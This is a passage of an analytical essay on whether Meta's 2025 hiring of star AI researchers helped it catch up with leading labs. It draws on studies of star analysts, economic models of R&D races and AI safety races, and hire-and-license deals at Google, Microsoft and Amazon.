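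The scores put Meta well ahead of where it had been in April 2025 but not level with the leaders. Zuckerberg had written that the new lab would get to the frontier "in the next year or so". Fourteen months later, Meta had very nearly reached it on the index of early September 2026, but by the late October index it was trailing again, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Hires, chips and data

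Meta hired the researchers at the same time as it added a lot of new equipment, bought a large stake in a data company and brought in new management. Any of these changes could have improved its models, and Meta has not published anything that separates their effects.

The tenfold reduction in compute is the best evidence that the new researchers made a difference, because Meta could not have achieved it by adding chips. But Meta would have gained some of it without them, as methods spread through papers, open models and ordinary job changes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 2.8 in the year between Maverick and Muse Spark. That leaves a factor of about 3.5, or less if the field has sped up since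 2023.

Maverick was also a poor starting point. DeepSeek's V3 had beaten it in independent tests, so part of the saving came from correcting mistakes that other companies had not made. Meta does claim that its new recipe is significantly more efficient than the leading base models (networks after pre-training but before post-training) it could compare with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their base models private, so the comparison most likely covers only open-weight models. If correct, the claim would show that the team had gone beyond what Meta could have copied from public releases, but not that it had caught up with the labs the recruits came from.

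The hires probably also helped Meta release a reasoning model sooner and made it work better at launch. Eight of the eleven people in the June memo had worked on reasoning, and nine months later Meta had a competitive reasoning model with a training process it described as stable. Meta would almost certainly have built one without them, since DeepSeek had published a method in January 2025 and by 2026 many companies without star recruits had reasoning models of their own.

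Compute explains more of the later progress. Meta trained both Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, the gigawatt data centre it was building when the recruits signed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports an experiment on the effects of the extra scale. The researchers gave Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full varying amounts of time to think, and scored them on the kinds of task that post-training had concentrated on and on other kinds. Both models improved on both sets as they thought for longer. But when the two models scored the same on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. The base models may also have differed in data and design, so compute may not explain the whole difference.

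Data is the hardest part to assess. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health examples for Muse Spark, and it owned almost half of Scale, which supplied such material. Zuckerberg evidently still thought data was a weakness in early 2026, since he gave Saba's unit the job of supplying it.

Meta could separate some of these causes by training four small models at the same scale, one for each combination of recipe (Llama 4's or the new one) and data (Llama 4's or the new set). Suppose the new recipe alone cut the compute needed by a factor of four, the new data alone by a factor of two, and both together by a factor of ten. The separate effects would multiply to a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of 1.25 would come from how well the recipe and data suited each other. Meta's researchers have very likely run tests like this, since they need them to choose a recipe.

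Such a test would measure the new methods without showing who was responsible for them. Long-standing employees worked on Muse Spark too, and some of them may have had the right ideas in 2024 and failed to get chips or permission to try them. If so, the improvement came from the reorganisation. To find out, Meta would have to check its records of who proposed each change and judge whether someone already on the staff would have proposed it within a few months.

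Outsiders can only compare companies. One would take another company that was behind in the spring of 2025 and expanded its computing at a similar rate, but hired no stars. If G is a company's distance from the leader on a common scale, the estimate is

(G_before − G_after for Meta) − (G_before − G_after for the other company)

If Meta closed 10 points and the other company 4, 6 points would come from something particular to Meta. But the hiring, the Scale deal and the reorganisation all took place within one summer, so even a perfect comparison could not separate their effects. Such a comparison is also unlikely to exist, because few companies can match Meta's spending. Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Even 50 researchers at Deitke's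 average pay would cost only about 1.5% of the plan's average yearly spending.

If Meta's progress had depended on what a few people knew, it should have slowed when they left. Pang had reportedly left before Muse Spark came out, and Meta still released improved versions in July, August and September. Either his contribution mattered less than one would expect from his pay, or he had already passed on what he knew.

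On this evidence, the hires deserve a substantial share of the credit for Muse Spark and a smaller share for Muse Wonder. They probably saved Meta some months, perhaps as much as a year, that it would have spent learning the same methods from papers and its own failures. That is roughly what Meta had paid for, but the labs that lost the researchers were still ahead of it a year later.

### Star analysts who changed banks

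Economists and management researchers have long asked whether star employees perform as well after they change employers. The best-known evidence comes from Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School, who studied stock analysts on Wall Street. Analysts are useful for studying this because their work is public and *Institutional Investor* magazine polls fund managers every year on who is best in each industry. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 of these ranked analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

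The performance of stars who changed banks fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Within three years, 36% had left the bank that hired them. The hiring bank's share price fell by about 0.7% on average when it announced that it had hired a star, as one would expect if banks suffered from the winner's curse and investors knew it.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that the decline was worst for analysts who moved to a weaker bank and for those who moved alone. Stars who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who moved to a stronger bank showed no significant decline. An analyst's results depend partly on colleagues, research support and a sales force that gets clients to listen, so a star who joins a weaker bank loses some of that help, while one who brings their team keeps more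 of it.

Something similar should apply to AI researchers. Someone who helped build o3 at OpenAI had the company's software for running experiments, its private tests and colleagues who already knew which ideas had failed. Meta had to rebuild much of this, which took nine months. By Groysberg's criteria, its recruits were making a risky move because they were leaving companies that were better than Meta at training models.

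The hires' prospects were better than that suggests in two respects. Several of the hires from OpenAI had worked on the same models, and Lucas Beyer moved with two colleagues, so Meta had hired something closer to parts of teams than a collection of individuals. Meta could also promise more compute for each researcher, so whether it counted as the weaker employer depends on whether chips or know-how mattered more.

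Star researchers differ from star analysts in what they leave behind. An analyst's skill at judging airlines or drug companies does little for the rest of the bank, and the bank loses it when the analyst leaves. A researcher who shows a lab how to keep reinforcement learning stable improves every model the lab trains afterwards, and the lab keeps the method. Meta could therefore gain from someone who stayed for seven months and never did as well there as at their previous employer. Losing the same person would have been expensive for a bank.

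AI methods also go out of date faster than knowledge of an industry, so most of what a recruit brings is useful in the first year or two. For a company hiring AI researchers, a 20% fall in performance in the first year would therefore matter more than Groysberg's finding that performance was still down after five years.

Groysberg's study would also be hard to repeat with AI researchers. Fund managers rank analysts by name, but hundreds of people work on a model, and outsiders often can't tell who did what now that labs publish less. Even among analysts, people become stars partly through luck, so their results tend to decline after their peak whether or not they change banks. Groysberg and his colleagues removed most of this problem by comparing stars who moved with stars who stayed, but some analysts may have moved because they could see their results were about to decline. A researcher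 at OpenAI with few ideas left would have had the same reason to accept Zuckerberg's offer.

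## When a contestant who is behind spends more and when it gives up

Meta responded to the failure of Llama 4 by spending more. Several standard economic models of research races predict that a competitor that has fallen behind will spend less, because it is less likely to win and so gains less from each extra dollar. Economists call this the discouragement effect. In other models, the follower works harder than the leader. The result depends mainly on how much the follower wants to win and whether it can still get ahead.

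### Why followers drop out or fight back

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which competitors adjust their efforts as it unfolds and luck affects their progress. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro had found the same pattern in a two-stage race between two companies in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985). A small lead in such a race tends to grow because the leading company does more research.

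A follower may even give up at once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a patent worth pursuing for one company but not for two that both persist to the end. Each company's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and research loses money until that chance is high enough. Suppose company A starts a month before company B. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where it can expect to profit from finishing the race, even against a rival. A will not quit after that, so B would lose money by continuing. B can foresee this from the start, so it stays out, although its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as A's.

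B may compete if it can leapfrog A, meaning overtake it and become the favourite. In one version of the model, the companies need a preliminary breakthrough before they can work on the final product, and a follower that gets it first jumps ahead. In another, companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Companies then compete hard while they are nearly even, and one drops out if the other gets far enough ahead. AI labs in 2025 met both conditions to some degree. Reasoning models had recently shown how much a new method could matter, and labs kept much of their work secret.

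Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied companies that compete in a market year after year instead of racing for one patent. Two companies are either level or one step apart. The one ahead earns a profit π, and the one behind earns nothing. The follower sometimes catches up without any research, by copying the leader at a rate h. If the companies do not discount the future, their research efforts are

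n(level) = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

n(behind) = √(h² + n(level)² + 2π) − h − n(level)

where Δ measures how fiercely level companies compete. It runs from 0.5, when they collude and split the leader's profit, to 1, when they compete all of it away. With h at 0.1 and π at 0.5, raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 increases a level company's research from 0.61 to 0.90, because getting ahead becomes the only way to make money. The follower's research falls from 0.46 to 0.35, because catching up now leads only to a price war.

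Aghion and colleagues compared this with the patents of 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, as expected if both effects were at work. But the data describe whole industries and do not show how any one company reacts to falling behind. In the model, the leader does no research because, if it advanced, the follower would immediately learn its previous technology. A discouraged follower spends less than a company level with its rival, but still more than the leader.

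This kind of discouragement probably affected Meta less than it would a company that sells access to its models. Even after catching up, such a company would have had to compete with several others offering much the same product. Meta planned to use its models in its own apps, where it would not have to match a competitor's price.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives followers a further reason to work hard. A company adds to its stock of knowledge z by doing research u and forgets a fraction δ of it over time, so the stock changes at the rate u − δz. Its chance of success at any moment is

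λu + γz^ψ

where λ, γ and ψ set how much current and past research contribute. A company with a large stock may succeed even if it does little today, so it can afford to relax. As the race goes on, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less in the early stages if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. Doraszelski's example is the race to sequence the human genome. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000.

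Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers' model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002) and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran another patent-race experiment and found results closer to the theory. On average, players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

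### A contest between unequal sides

A simple contest shows how a strong enough desire to win can overcome discouragement. Let the leader spend x₁ and the follower x₂, and let the leader win with probability

p = a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)

The number a is the leader's advantage. If a is 3, each dollar the leader spends does as much as three of the follower's. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a survey of such contests, attributes this multiplier to the economist Baik. The survey distinguishes a contestant's strength from its motivation, the value it places on winning. The leader values winning at V₁ and the follower at V₂.

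The leader chooses x₁ to make p·V₁ − x₁ as large as possible, and the follower chooses x₂ to do the same for (1 − p)·V₂ − x₂. Each stops spending when one more dollar would raise its expected winnings by exactly a dollar:

a·x₂·V₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1

a·x₁·V₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Comparing the two equations gives x₂·V₁ = x₁·V₂, or x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂. Each side therefore spends in proportion to how much it wants to win, whoever is stronger. Replacing x₁ with x₂·V₁/V₂ in the second equation gives

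x₂ = a·V₁·V₂² / (a·V₁ + V₂)²

| Leader's advantage | Value of winning (leader, follower) | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning | Follower's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 100, 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 100, 100 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 1 (level) | 100, 200 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% | 88.9 |
| 3 | 100, 200 | 24 | 48 | 40% | 32 |

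When both sides value winning at 100, a threefold advantage cuts the spending of each by a quarter. The follower spends less because its money is less effective, and the leader can then spend less too. But if the follower instead values winning at 200, it spends slightly more than it did before falling behind. It had been the clear favourite, and its rival's advantage makes the contest closer, so an extra dollar is more likely to change the result. If the leader's advantage kept growing, the follower's spending would eventually fall in this case too.

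The follower never gives up entirely in this contest, because it can always spend a very small amount. A frontier lab can't do that, because it needs a data centre and a staff before it can compete. The follower's expected gain is V₂ multiplied by the square of its chance of winning. If entry costs 10, a follower with an expected gain of 6.25 stays out, while one with a gain of 32 still competes. Meta had already paid much of this entry cost, since its advertising systems needed data centres regardless of how good its language models were.

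Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that this formula is a special case, which limits how far one can rely on it. Apart from a close variant, they found no other widely used model in which both sides cut their effort as they become less equal. In another simple contest they examine, the stronger side spends more, the weaker side spends less, and the total rises. They also cite studies of sport in which a superstar's presence made other golfers and chess players perform worse but made sprinters and swimmers perform better. They conclude that discouragement has no robust theoretical foundation, at least in single-round contests. Discouragement therefore seems possible for a company that is behind, but predicting it would require knowing a good deal about that company.

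### Hiring from the leader

Most of these models treat effort as money that each side spends on its own research, but a company that hires its competitor's staff also reduces what the competitor can do. Suppose the leading lab has 100 researchers and the trailing lab has 60. If the trailing lab hires ten people from universities, the gap falls from 40 to 30. If it hires ten from the leader, the gap falls to 20, because the leader also loses ten. If the trailing lab cares only about the gap, it should therefore be willing to pay up to twice as much for a researcher who works for the leader as for an equally good one who doesn't.

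The difference in research output is smaller. In Tadepalli's formula, progress grows as labour to the power 0.55, so if both labs have the same amount of compute, a lab with 100 researchers progresses 32% faster than one with 60. If the smaller lab hires ten researchers from outside the two labs, the leader's advantage falls to 22%. If it hires them from the leader, the advantage falls to 15%. The leader still progresses faster in either case, so the gap between the two labs' models keeps growing, but more slowly. To catch up, the trailing lab must also gain knowledge that would otherwise have taken it months to discover.

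Head counts are a poor measure of how much a hire helps Meta or hurts OpenAI, because OpenAI still has any method that a recruit passes on to Meta. The hire may therefore help Meta far more than one extra worker's labor would, and hurt OpenAI much less than it helps Meta. In Doraszelski's model, the recruit adds directly to Meta's stock of knowledge z. OpenAI loses only the knowledge that nobody else there has, which is more likely to concern recent failures than a method that hundreds of colleagues use every day.

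The leader can also hire replacements. If it replaces all ten with equally good people, it is back to 100, and the trailing lab has gained no more than it would have from ten outside hires. In 2025 OpenAI hired far more people than it lost, though new employees take time to learn the work and may be less able than those who left.

When several companies compete, one that hires away a rival's researchers also helps its other rivals. If Meta takes ten researchers from OpenAI, its headcount rises by 20 relative to OpenAI's but by only ten relative to Google's, and Google gains ten on OpenAI without spending anything. Meta therefore paid the whole cost of weakening OpenAI and got only part of the benefit.

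Judged by headcount alone, Meta weakened OpenAI very little. A leaked list of 44 employees at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described by Wccftech, showed that about 18 (40%) had come from OpenAI. That is under 2% of the roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers who received OpenAI's special bonuses that August. If the hires were worth what Meta paid, it was almost certainly because of their knowledge and skills, with the damage to OpenAI a minor benefit.

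### Why Meta kept spending

On the podcast *Access* in September 2025, Zuckerberg said it was quite possible that AI was a bubble. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Molla, *Zuckerberg: AI might be a bubble*). He feared that if superintelligence came sooner than expected, a company that had built too slowly would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

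In the contest, V₂ is how much more winning is worth than losing. Zuckerberg said he expected AI to determine which companies could make the best new products, which is a reason to think V₂ was enormous. A chief executive who has already committed the money has a strong incentive to say this, but Zuckerberg's spending is consistent with it.

Meta's finances made the gamble easier. Meta could survive a $200 billion loss spread over several years, though it would wipe out about two and a half years of operating income at the mid-2025 rate. A company that has to raise money from investors gives up part of its future profits with every dollar it raises. If each dollar it spends effectively costs it two, it behaves in the contest as if winning were worth half as much. For the follower in the table, V₂ would fall from 200 to 100 and spending from 48 to 18.75.

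Because Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, V₂ is largely his estimate of what winning is worth. Shareholders who think winning is worth half as much can sell their shares, but they cannot make him spend less. At most public companies, a chief executive who wanted to risk $200 billion on catching up would have to convince directors whom shareholders could replace.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that Meta was not at the frontier and that its approach to hiring was "probably rational" from its own perspective "because they're behind and they need to do something" (Sharma, 2025, *Why Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls Meta's AI poaching 'rational'*). His remark carries some weight because he had researchers to lose and no obvious reason to defend Zuckerberg's judgement, though he was also telling those researchers that Meta was behind.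 He did not say how much it was rational to pay. He also assumed that Meta would stay in the race, whereas in Fudenberg and colleagues' model a company that is behind should first ask whether it can ever become the favourite.

A less dramatic explanation is that Meta was buying better technology for its own products and would have done so wherever it stood among the labs. When Zuckerberg published his plans for "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, Fortune (2025) found them oddly modest compared with what other labs' leaders were promising and joked that he just wanted people to make better Reels, Instagram's short videos. According to Fortune (2026), his August 2026 essay was grander but still focused on what ordinary users would get, such as tutoring and tools for starting a business. Meta's later success with small, cheap models also fits this explanation.

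A company that only wanted good models for its apps could have licensed one or adapted an open one such as DeepSeek's, for much less than Meta paid for Scale AI. Meta's finance chief expected no meaningful revenue from generative AI in 2025 or 2026, so no product required the hires to arrive that summer. The urgency of the campaign and Zuckerberg's choice of people who had built the leaders' reasoning models make more sense if he was trying to catch up. He may well have wanted to catch up for the sake of the products, and he gave both reasons in his remark about being out of position.

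Meta's behaviour shows that a contestant who is behind does not always give up, but it can't confirm any of the models. Each offers a possible explanation: Meta may have placed a high value on winning, hoped to leapfrog its rivals or needed to rebuild its stock of knowledge. Meta was also an unusual follower, because few companies have both so much income and a founder whom nobody can overrule.

### Why the models leave out slowing down

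In all of these models, a company reduces its effort because it expects to lose or is far enough ahead to relax, never because the technology might be dangerous. Its payoff is the prize minus the cost of research, and neither includes harm to other people. If winning the contest above caused $500 billion of damage to outsiders, both equations would stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little incentive to prevent them, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

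Slowing down becomes a sensible choice once the danger threatens the company's own payoff. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two companies that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Every advance carries some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits forever. Each company compares two rates: how fast its profits grow as it advances, in proportional terms, and how likely disaster is at that moment. If both companies can see at once when the other stops, neither will go further than

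τ = (1/κ) · ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the initial risk and κ is how quickly it rises. β is the rate at which the prize grows as the technology improves, and γ is how strongly a lead increases a company's share of the prize. With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the companies stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if a lead brings no extra share (γ = 0). If γ = 1, rivalry may push them to about 3.5, although the risk at each level is the same.

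A lab also bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake in the future, while each lab counts only its own stake when it decides how fast to go. In his example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months if they chose a common pace to protect their combined stakes. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, since Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into research.

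In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the potential shared catastrophe is. This can happen when a lab believes that its competitors will go ahead regardless. If it held back, it would lose the prize without preventing the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do stop, because each knows that the other will respond.

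### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, includes safety in a model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

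A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability and one can easily overtake another by cutting safety.

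The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. It loses ε/n, because it would have won 1/n of the time anyway and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does. The gain and the loss are equal when

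s = μ / (e·n)

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases.

When every team knows every capability, the strongest team sets its safety according to its lead, Δ, over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. That would be its chance of success, and so its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s·(1 − e). It prefers not to fight as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. A leader with a smaller lead therefore has to accept less safety to stay ahead.

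The report's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2. In the middle case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes a race safer wherever there is any danger to reduce. More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Surprisingly, a race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell when cutting corners would decide the race.

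In this model, a follower that gains on the leader makes the race more dangerous even if it never wins. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The leader still builds the first AI, but it cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Hiring from the leader strengthens the follower and weakens the leader, so it narrows the gap faster than hiring from elsewhere. It may also raise enmity, as Mark Chen's reaction at OpenAI suggests. Armstrong and colleagues would like to reduce enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects.

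Teams in the model cannot buy capability, so it doesn't show whether a follower would prefer to hire people or to cut safety. All the teams have the same enmity towards one another, and they choose their level of safety once, without being able to observe the others and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. A lab that expected to escape the worst of a disaster would take more risks than these teams do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of the simplifications and suggest that others refine the model, for example by making knowledge of capabilities uncertain.

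Their finding about information, which concerns knowledge of how capable the teams are, is the easiest to misapply. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when companies can see whether a rival has stopped, and they reach a nearly opposite conclusion. If companies find this out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if each could have immediately seen the other stop. Labs could therefore be safer if they knew less about each other's models and more about whether their rivals had actually slowed down. In practice, it would be hard to provide one kind of information without the other.

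In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the leader takes the risks that decide the race and the second team holds back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports some evidence for the reverse from an experiment on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

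Players behaved about equally unsafely whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applied when both players had just chosen safely, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis adjusted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those ahead were estimated to take slightly more risks than those behind.

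## What other trailing AI companies did

Meta was one of several rich companies that trailed the leaders after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and xAI were all behind at some point in the next four years, and so were many start-ups with much less money. All the large companies except Apple bid heavily for researchers, as Meta did. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon did much of their bidding by paying start-ups for deals that let them hire most of a team at once.

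### Google after ChatGPT

Google had fallen behind in products more than in research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that the leading language models use, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped build a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Google would not release it, so Shazeer left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurriedly announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for it contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

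In April 2023 Google merged its two main research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The merger cost little because everyone involved already worked for Alphabet. That December Google announced its first Gemini models. The best of them roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

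Google then paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. Shazeer agreed to return as part of the deal, and people at Google widely considered this the main reason for the fee, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in its last funding round. That round had valued the company at $1 billion, so the new price implied a value of around $2.5 billion. Google therefore paid roughly what the whole company would have cost, but did not acquire it.

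Shazeer stayed for about 22 months before he left for OpenAI, so the $2.7 billion deal cost Google about $120 million for each month he stayed. That figure overstates what Google paid for Shazeer alone, because Google also hired some of his colleagues and kept whatever he had taught the Gemini team. He personally made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

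By March 2025 Google was back among the leaders, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top of LMArena's ranking. Shazeer was one of Gemini's technical leaders, but he had been back for only seven months, and Google had already matched GPT-4 without him. Alphabet was also spending far more on equipment, with its capital spending rising from about $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025. The Character.AI fee equaled about 5% of its $52.5 billion in capital spending in 2024.

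### How a hire-and-license deal works

In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the whole company. Microsoft made one of the first in AI in March 2024, with Inflection, a start-up whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier co-founded DeepMind. Inflection had built its own language models and a friendly chatbot called Pi, which few people used. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the parts of the deal:

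1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees and hired almost all of them. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist.
2. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
3. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
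5. Microsoft agreed that some of the people it had hired would help Inflection's new staff for a transition period.

The CMA removed the amounts from its published decision, but *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) puts the licence fees at $650 million.

Microsoft could have recruited the same people without paying Inflection anything. It told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that the recruits could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit; the waiver protected Microsoft itself. Buying Inflection outright would have brought Pi's users and trademark, which Microsoft had no use for because it already had a chatbot. A purchase would also have been harder to keep out of merger review.

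Microsoft argued that the CMA had no merger to review because Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign, the deal did not depend on how many of them accepted jobs at Microsoft, and Inflection still owned its products and could license them to others. The CMA disagreed, reasoning that a team and its shared knowledge can amount to a business even with no other assets, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. It concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting individuals on the open market, since this team arrived with projects and ways of working already in place. The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had a very small share of chatbot use and competitors could easily copy its features.

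The CMA's reasoning about teams is consistent with Groysberg's finding that star analysts did better when they moved with colleagues. This suggests that a trailing lab may get a more useful group from a hire-and-license deal than from the same number of separate hires, as long as the group stays.

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer). Adept kept about a third of its employees. According to Albergotti, it received around $25 million, and its investors roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in. If Amazon paid both sums and 50 people moved, it spent almost $9 million per person before any salaries. Adept's founders arranged the repayment because they did not want their backers to lose money. Albergotti points out that people who may later want to start another company cannot easily abandon the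 investors in the last one. This helps explain why a buyer would pay so much for staff who are free to leave, so the price partly reflects how much the start-up had raised rather than how good its researchers are.

The US Federal Trade Commission questioned Amazon about its deal with Adept and was examining whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal to avoid telling regulators about a merger, according to The Star's *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). Neither inquiry forced the companies to give up the people they had hired.

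### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft began this period with an unusual advantage for a trailing lab, because it had invested in OpenAI, the leader, since 2019 and could use OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot. Microsoft's own large models were much weaker. MAI-1-preview, the first that Suleyman's group trained from start to finish, entered LMArena's ranking in about 13th place in August 2025. The Financial Times had reported in July that Microsoft had hired more than 20 people from DeepMind, Suleyman's former company.

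That autumn Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI and announced a superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to catch up. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now free to pursue superintelligence itself while still working closely with OpenAI. Microsoft had bought large numbers of chips to become self-sufficient, though he would not say how many. In spring 2026 he expected to need another year or two to match the leading language models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*.

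In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the computing power, as Ehsan reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026). The model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for any one token. The comparison measured how well the models predict patterns in information, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), 凤凰网's summary of Business Insider's report. This tests only pre-training, and OpenAI soon had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

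Suleyman based the comparison on technical information about OpenAI's models that Microsoft held as OpenAI's partner. Few of Meta's recruits could legally have brought such details with them. A trailing company that licenses a leader's model may therefore gain some of the knowledge it would otherwise have to hire for, if it can negotiate terms as generous as Microsoft's. Suleyman had a reason to praise his own team, but Microsoft also stood to lose money by persuading people that OpenAI was inefficient, because its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion.

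### Amazon, from Adept to Ergo

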